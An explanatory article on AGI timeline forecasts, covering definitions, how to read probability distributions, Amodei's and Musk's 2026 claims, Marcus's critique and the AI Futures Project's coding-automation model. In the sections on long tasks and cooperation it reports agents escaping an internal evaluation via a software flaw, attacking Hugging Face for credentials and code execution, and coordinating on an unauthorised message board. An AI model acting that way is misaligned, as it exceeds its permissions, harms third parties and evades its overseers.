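# Forecasts of when AGI will arrive: the 2026 claim, the estimates for the 2030s, and what current AI systems still fail at

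## What a forecast of AGI says and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a system that does one thing, such as play chess or translate text. There is no universally accepted test for it. Companies, governments and researchers still forecast when it will arrive, because the date affects investment, regulation and how much time remains to make such systems safe. These forecasts are usually called *timelines*. A full timeline gives the probability, for each coming year, that a stated milestone will be reached in that year.

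Some heads of AI companies said that AGI could arrive in 2026, while many forecasters and researchers put it in the 2030s or later. Part of this gap is a real dispute about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, notes that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different dates. Some of the gap comes instead from mistakes in how people make and report forecasts. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists fourteen common mistakes, including forecasting very different things under the same name, keeping a single year but dropping the error bars, and confusing what could happen with what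 will.

### One word, several events

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots how the forecasts of fifteen people and groups have changed, using a single definition: AI can do most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans. The comparison is useful, though its author admits that the definition fits some of the fifteen only loosely.

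Surveys of AI researchers use stricter definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" applies the same test to every occupation. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, instead forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI capable enough to cause civilisation-scale changes.

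| Bar | What has to be true | Does physical work count? | Possible or deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cognitive work automated | AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people | No | Possible |
| Every task done better and more cheaply | Unaided machines can outdo human workers at any task | Yes by the wording, though some respondents may have thought only of mental tasks | Possible |
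| Every occupation automated | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Yes; the preceding questions name truck drivers and surgeons | Possible, though some respondents may have had actual adoption in mind |
| Civilisational change | AI has, for example, doubled the pace of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable | Not a condition in itself; the effect decides | Mostly deployed, since the effects have to show in the world |

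Researchers give very different dates for the middle two rows, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the newest round of the survey, the year by which they gave even odds was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last row also partly concerns capability, since one of Ord's examples is an AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, whether or not it ever does.

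The last column is the easiest to misread. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both tasks and occupations. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to definitions, yet their summary says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. They also define "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. In one place it means AI that can do every task, and in another it means AI that can carry out most human professions at the level of a typical human, a definition from an older survey.

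Their chapter usefully separates three stages that a forecast may refer to. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then it enters widely used products and workflows. Later, its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. How long the stages take is uncertain. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

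Some forecasters put numbers on the delay. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecasts a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do those jobs and actually doing half of them, and gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years. AI may therefore not be doing half of those jobs until a decade after his 2034 date. Ord gives another reason to expect delay. He compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate, who could get any entry-level job but lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires. He guesses that acquiring these would add between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

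A definition can also be too strict and too loose at once. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that these include general robotic skills, which lag behind the rest, so a system that could do most remote jobs might still fail to meet them. The conditions also don't require sustained work over long periods or new scientific insight, so a system might meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

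Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "AGI" and speaks instead of "powerful AI", which he defined in 2024 with a list of properties. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts AGI but also forecasts when a narrower milestone will arrive before it, which its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) calls the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

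Ord argues in Forethought's essay that "AGI" is vague but can still be forecast. He compares it to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain above them. Seeing it from a distance helps them plan, since they know to rope themselves together and bring cameras. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that no single step takes them into the cloud, but at some point they are certainly inside it, and later they are certainly above it. AGI is the cloud, and superintelligence is the clear air above it. For Ord, the concept is most useful from a distance and least useful at the cloud's edge, which he thinks is close. He mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that frontier systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but calls the matter debatable.

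So two people may agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The criteria make a vague term precise, but the forecast is then about when those conditions will be met, which may not be when people would say AGI has arrived.

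### Reading a spread of probabilities

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a definition and, at the start of 2026, gives these chances. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 40% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

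The most likely single years are 2027 and 2028, at 15% each. (The 40% for 2030 to 2050 covers 21 years, so each year gets a little under 2% if it is spread evenly.) The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, which is from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before this interval and a 10% chance that it arrives after it or never. Forecasters prefer medians partly because "never" has no date, which makes it impossible to calculate an average year.

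Three journalists could each write an honest headline from this table:

- "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028"
- "Even chance of AGI by the end of 2029"
- "AGI may be more than twenty years away"

The first sounds confident, but the forecaster gives AGI only a 30% chance of arriving in those two years and a 60% chance of not arriving by the end of 2028. The third is based on the remaining 10%. A chief executive with these same beliefs could truthfully say that AGI could arrive in 2026, while thinking it nine times more likely that it won't.

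Real forecasts have a similar shape, with an early peak and a long tail. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is prominent among those who expect AGI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the distribution Ord reports peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five. Ord suggests that "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, even though it leaves out some of the information in the distribution. He suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from this. On Ord's own distribution, AI could transform the world within a few years, as people worried about AI say, and ten or twenty years is also more likely than a few,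 as more conservative voices say.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many forecast dates depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they quote the date. A common one is "if progress is not slowed". In the question about every task, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who thought a ruinous war was quite likely could therefore still have named an early year. The question about every occupation didn't include this instruction, which is another reason not to compare the two medians directly. A forecast that extends today's growth in spending and computing power usually depends on the same condition, whether or not its author states it.

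The other common form of forecast estimates when AGI will arrive on the condition that it arrives before a certain date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

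The unconditional chance of AGI by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. For 2050 that is half of 80%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by then, along with 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, but the heading over the institute's own summary gives 2050 without the condition.

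### What the forecasters are looking at

Most of the evidence behind these dates comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. The systems tested are increasingly agents, AI models that take a series of actions with tools such as a browser or an email account to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use them to tell good systems apart.

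Benchmarks are also restricted to "clean", close-ended tasks because they have to run automatically, quickly and often, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains. A clean task, such as making a program pass a given set of tests, is well specified and has a result that someone can check quickly. A messy task has unclear goals, information scattered over many people and files, and feedback that is late or ambiguous. Most jobs contain many messy tasks. Epoch AI's example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark meant to indicate how near AI is to automating jobs. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the effect on the economy remained muted.

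Forecasts can differ greatly depending on which milestone they cover. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the work is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

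One cause of the difference is a training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and training strengthens whatever produced the successes. The method suits mathematics and programming because attempts are easy to check. It is poorly suited to running a café because, according to Wiblin's interview, a model learning that trade by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

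AI systems beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. This makes the choice of AGI definition matter more. If AI improved evenly at everything, it would reach "most cognitive work" and "every task" at about the same time. With uneven progress, AI can't do "every task" until its weakest skill is good enough, and that skill may trail the average by many years.

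Forecasters disagree about how much AI's weakness at messy work should count against its fast progress on clean work. If skill at clean work carries over to messy work after a lag, trends on clean benchmarks can date AGI reasonably well. If messy work depends on something AI cannot learn from automatically checked tasks, those trends may continue for years without leading to AGI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts the nature of this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He considers the best attempts to measure it so far to be some odd experiments in which AI managers run simulated vending machines, a real shop and a real café.

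## The claim that AGI would arrive in 2026

Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, did the most to link AGI with 2026, though neither simply said it would arrive then. Amodei first named 2026 as the earliest possible year and later as part of a likely range. Musk adopted it when his earlier date, the end of 2025, had nearly arrived.

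### What Amodei and Anthropic said

In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", but could also take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* concluded that he had no clear timeline, and added that Anthropic was looking for new investors at the time.

Amodei was more definite three months later, at the end of January 2025, when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He was arguing that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China, and the near date made his case more urgent, since it meant that whoever had millions of chips in those two years would have such systems.

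He started from the steady return on larger training budgets. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less, and he guessed that they were cutting the cost about fourfold a year. A company that spends ten times as much as it did a year ago therefore gets the effect of a fortyfold increase in spending, which in his example would add about 32 percentage points. Companies had also only just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and early spending on a new method brings large gains.

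The argument is weak in its step from the curve to a date. The curve describes scores on tasks that researchers can measure, and Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning had helped most with "objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding competitions. It doesn't show which score would amount to being smarter than almost everyone at almost everything. Predicting a year requires estimating that score separately, and Amodei didn't explain his guess.

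Over the next few weeks Anthropic stated the same expectation with varying certainty. After an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". On 6 March Anthropic (2025) told the White House, in a submission on AI policy, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Near the top of the same document, it predicted without qualification that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic then wrote in a summary on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he had said only that it could happen that soon.

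Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI that Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and might also be "considerably further out". He saw "a decent chance" of it within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. One to two years from the essay's date is January 2027 to January 2028, so his earliest date was no longer in 2026.

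The essay also gives more weight to a feedback loop. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models, and he thought AI might be only one to two years from building its successor by itself. If the exponential improvement of recent years continued, he wrote, it could not "possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than people at essentially everything. He was not certain that it would continue, but he cited a decade of evidence that it would.

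### What Musk said

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, quotes the guess in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. That month Musk gave Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund, a slightly looser date, "probably next year, within two years", which Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years*. When a Google product manager asked Musk in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year".

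Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) mentioned that exchange again a few weeks before the end of 2025, when Musk was saying that xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026. In October 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), he had given xAI's model Grok 5 a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI, which is the only probability in any of these statements.

Musk's best-known statement about 2026 comes from his talk at Davos on 22 January. In the World Economic Forum's official transcript, he says there "might" be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and then, "I would say no later than next year". So he allowed for 2027 from the start, but some press reports left this out. NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports him as saying that AI was "already" smarter than any individual human. He also said at Davos that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030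 or 2031. In April 2024 he had expected AI's total computing power to exceed that of all humans in five years, which would be 2029.

Two months after Davos, Musk seemed to give a later date. He replied to a social media post that roughly three years sounded about right, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026). That would mean 2029, but an offhand reply is weak evidence of a considered view.

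By the end of August, Musk had changed "might" to "will". On the 31st he wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding only work that involves "shaping atoms". The post came out of an exchange about AI agents that had found and exploited an unknown software flaw on their own. Raj (2026) reproduces the exchange in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) quotes another post from soon afterwards, in which he wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or in 2028 at the latest.

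The table sorts the main statements by how strongly they were worded.

| Said | Milestone | Strength | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Probably | About the end of 2025 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | Could, as early as 2026 | None |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely | End of 2027 |
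| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Country of geniuses" | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025, submission | Powerful AI | Will, during this administration | January 2029 |
| Anthropic, March 2025, website | Powerful AI | "We expect" it "will" | Early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | Decent chance in one to two years, very strong chance in a few | None that is exact |
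| Musk, January 2026 | Smarter than any human | Might by the end of 2026, "no later than" 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026 | Anything digital, at a superhuman level | Will | End of 2027 |

Only Musk's first date has passed. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, that won't disprove anything Amodei himself said. He was uncertain and, to his credit, wrote that he was. People who quoted him as predicting AGI for 2026 were citing a prediction he hadn't written.

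### Amodei's properties and the systems of late 2026

Amodei's 2024 list has six properties, and he repeated it word for word in January 2026. It is the most detailed standard either man has set, and current systems can be checked against it one property at a time.

**Intelligence.** Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires it to be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. Current systems come closest in mathematics and programming. In January 2026, Amodei reported that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding to AI. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) objected in September that AI still makes things up and can't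 write Pulitzer-worthy books and articles, as the smartest people can. Current systems only partly meet this requirement, because it covers most relevant fields and their clear successes are in a few.

The system must have all the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and must use them all with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. Agents now have most of this access but lack the skill. When researchers put them in charge of shops or give them freelance jobs, they still fail at work that competent people manage.

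**Long tasks without supervision.** Amodei wants a system that can work on its own for hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". Redwood Research's account suggests that AI already does much of this for software that is easy to check. In other work, assistants can lose track of important information over a long task and still need supervision, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

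An incident in the summer of 2026 bears on the second half of that sentence. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in the software Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. By Raj's account of OpenAI's report, about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and ran code on its production servers. These agents could pursue a long and difficult task without help, but a smart employee would have asked before breaking into another company.

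**Control of physical tools.** Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires that it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, but not that it has a body. This requirement is modest, and current systems probably meet it wherever the equipment takes commands from software. Robots remain poor. At Davos, Musk described Tesla's humanoid robots as doing simple tasks in the factory, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. But Amodei requires only that AI can control existing robots, so their limitations don't count against the AI.

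**Numbers and speed.** A developer must be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Models do read and write far faster than people. As for the number of copies, Amodei noted in the definition itself that it matched the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. On his own figures, then, 2026 was early for this property however good the models were. (He is loose about the speed. Later in the same essay AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, and a few words on they take ten actions for each of ours.)

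**Cooperation between copies.** The copies can work on separate tasks or work together as people do. The most striking example so far comes from the same incident. Before the attack, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. This showed that copies can organise themselves for a purpose nobody had approved, though there were about a thousand of them rather than a million.

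The systems of late 2026 are not powerful AI. They have most of the required access and much of the required speed, and they can cooperate, but they fall short in breadth and reliability, which are harder to fix by buying more chips. They come closer to meeting the list that Anthropic sent to the White House in 2025. That list requires abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, but omits superhuman skill with every interface and the millions of copies. A company could one day announce that it had met the 2025 list while still failing the original one.

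### Claims that AGI is already here

Some people think AGI has already arrived. The February 2026 piece in *Nature* that Ord mentions made this case for the frontier systems of the time. Its standard for AGI must be well below Amodei's, which even later systems don't meet. A good argument for a lower standard is that no human is smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields, and a test for human-level intelligence that every human would fail is too hard. But the arrival of AGI in this weaker sense tells a government or an employer little about what comes next, since such systems already exist and people still do most of the work.

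Others have gone further and spoken of the singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people drive progress too fast for anyone to follow. Marcus answered Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced a long way on some and much less on others, so he doubts there will ever be a single moment when the singularity arrives. If there is, he doesn't expect it this decade. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used the word "foothills", which Marcus considers a safer description of the current state of AI.

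### Marcus's case against Musk, and the replies to it

Marcus published his post on Musk's predictions on 2 September 2026, two days after Musk's claim about "anything digital". His main complaint is that Musk repeated his April 2024 prediction and quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. The dates support this, since Musk put superhuman AI about 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. Free Press Journal describes the same record as a shrinking timeline, because in 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything between 2030 and 2040. Both descriptions fit, because his predicted date moved much earlier between 2017 and 2024 and has since moved later almost as fast as time has passed.

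Marcus is a little unfair on one point, because Musk had already given 2027 as his outer limit at Davos. In the August post, Musk kept that limit, dropped the earlier of his two dates, and was more certain about the later one. He also changed the milestone. "Anything digital" excludes physical work, which "smarter than any human" had not addressed, but it requires superhuman performance at every task on a computer.

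He also accuses Musk of a commercial motive, because the predictions are so often wrong, and always in the direction that helps Musk's share prices. He argues that reporters should examine that record and motive as political reporters would, but that they mostly just repeat the claim. This is a good reason to give Musk's predictions little weight, but it isn't evidence that AGI is further away, since he would have the same motive whether it was two years off or twenty. Company heads can also have other motives. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

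In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but he didn't take it. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million after the April 2024 prediction, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus offered another $1 million bet in 2026. Musk answered none of these later offers. His silence is only weak evidence that he wouldn't stand behind his dates, because a million dollars is trivial to him and accepting would mostly have given a critic publicity.

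A bet that someone did accept is more informative. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed with Marcus on ten tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027, the same as Musk's. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

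In his September post, Marcus counted "approximately zero" of the ten tasks as solved, but he is a party to the bet, and its terms leave the decision to a panel of judges. He says ordinary people can do some of the tasks and only exceptional people can do others. The hardest tasks are therefore a fair test of Musk's promise of superhuman performance at everything digital, but a poor test of AGI in the ordinary sense, because an AI that never writes a great novel could still do most of the world's office work.

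The best reply to Marcus is that AI kept advancing while Musk's dates slipped. Guillermo Rauch, the software executive whose post prompted Musk's August prediction, had thought that AI agents could help people find serious vulnerabilities but had not yet reached the point of exploiting them on their own. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that people were "almost running out" of things to say AI couldn't do. Musk can be a bad forecaster even if the field is moving quickly. His missed date shows that 2025 was too early, but it is little evidence about whether 2028 is too.

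Marcus responds that AI has scarcely moved the global economy so far, and he reproduces a press comment on poor new productivity estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve. This is strong evidence against claims that AI is already transforming output, but weaker evidence against a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because economic effects lag behind capabilities.

### The dates that replaced 2026

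Musk's date is now the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, and Amodei's one-to-two-year window runs to the start of 2028. Hassabis now gives nearly the same years, but his estimate has moved earlier while Musk's has moved later. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or perhaps sooner, and later in the year he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could come in two to three years, which Tom's Guide translates as 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The early end of his range had moved about two years closer in less than a year.

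Their milestones differ, so they agree less than their dates suggest. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. That is a lower bar than Amodei's "country of geniuses" and much lower than superhuman skill at everything digital. Someone who gives 2028 for the lowest bar would presumably give a later year for the others.

In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis also said that AI models still need continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. Today's models don't automatically update what they know from new experience, and they can solve a difficult mathematical problem and then make a basic logical mistake. He regards these as unsolved research problems, so his forecast depends on researchers solving them within two or three years.

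## The AI Futures Project's forecast from the automation of coding

The AI Futures Project has published the calculation behind its forecast, unlike Musk, Amodei and Hassabis, who gave only dates. Visitors to its website can replace the guesses in the calculation and see how the date changes. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each supply their own set of guesses, and Brendan Halstead added a third in August 2026. They first forecast when AI will take over the coding at a leading AI company, a milestone they call the automated coder. They then estimate how fast research will progress from there to AGI, which they define as AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

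### From task lengths to a date

The calculation starts from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models and keeps a running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 4.9 hours, not that it can work for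 that long itself.

Until the middle of 2024 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and since then it has doubled about every four, as Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. If the doubling continues at a steady pace, a forecaster needs only one more number, the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. The time left is then:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

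The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Wiblin says the best models often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, so this example uses 16 hours as the present 50% horizon. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must become 125 times as long. That takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The table shows the same calculation for other requirements and for an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

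| Present horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | 1 working year | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 3 working years | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | 1 working year | 9.3 | 37 | 65 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | 125 working years | 16.3 | 65 | 114 |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year for an automated coder. Lifland requires an 80% horizon of 125 years, as he explained in a comment on the project's site. Part of the disagreement is about how to count a project that many people work on at once, since 125 engineers do 125 years of work in one year. Lifland also thinks an automated coder would have to be more reliable than Kokotajlo thinks it would.

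Under the formula, Lifland's requirement, which is 125 times as long as Kokotajlo's, adds seven doublings, or 31 months at Lifland's preferred doubling time of 4.5 months. In the full AI Futures Model, it adds only 14 months. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the model's forecast for the automated coder is June 2028. Changing his doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moves the forecast to October 2028, and also raising the requirement to 125 years moves it to December 2029, within a month of the forecast from Lifland's own numbers.

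The later doublings take so little time because both men assume that horizons grow *superexponentially*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their reason, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the doublings will start to speed up, and the forecast depends heavily on that. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried steady doubling with his other numbers unchanged, and his forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast was 2030.

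The model includes two further corrections. First, it ties progress to *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, scaled up to account for better algorithms. If companies run short of chips, electricity or investors, effective compute grows more slowly, and so do the horizons. Second, it accounts for AI that writes code helping its makers improve the next AI, which makes progress somewhat faster even before the automated coder arrives.

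### How far METR's measurement can be trusted

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even its newly expanded task suite "now nearly saturated". When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May. Kokotajlo had predicted this problem in the AI Futures Project's December post, because building longer tasks and paying people to do them gets exponentially more expensive. He worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up, and nobody would be able to tell whether horizons were growing towards infinity or still doubling steadily. The forecast needs evidence on this question, which METR's current tasks can't provide.

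The existing measurements are also not very precise. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. The top of this range is almost two doublings above the bottom, so the starting point alone could shift the date by about eight months. The time humans need for the tasks is uncertain too. METR's testers are new to each codebase, and Wiblin suggests that an employee who already knew the software might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. If a company measured the requirement in its own engineers' hours, a tenfold correction would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

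METR's tasks also leave out some kinds of work, since they are fairly clean and come from what may be AI's best field. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, at the 50% horizon, a model completes about a third of tasks every time, another third some of the time and the last third never. Repeated attempts help with the middle third, but a company that had fired its programmers would have nobody to do the last third.

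Kokotajlo and Lifland also require horizons of far more than a month. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that horizons stop meaning much beyond one month at 80% reliability. Redwood Research now expects horizons of years or decades on easily checked software at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%, so a single number for the horizon describes very little.

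The pace may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning once this training takes up a large share of their computing power. Kokotajlo thought the same in December 2025. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the 37 months in the table would become 65.

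### Coding uplift and revenue

The project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, concedes most of this. Its authors call the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now give the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

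months needed = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now, that it will be 20 when the automated coder arrives, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model includes faster growth near the end and gives an earlier date. According to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's forecast page for Kokotajlo, this method gives a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

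Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizons but a much less certain starting point. An uplift of 20 or 30 has an obvious meaning, whereas nobody knows whether the right horizon is one year or 125 years. A METR study found a current uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder is 44 months away with an uplift of 1.04 today, 33 months away with 1.2, and 13 months away with 4.

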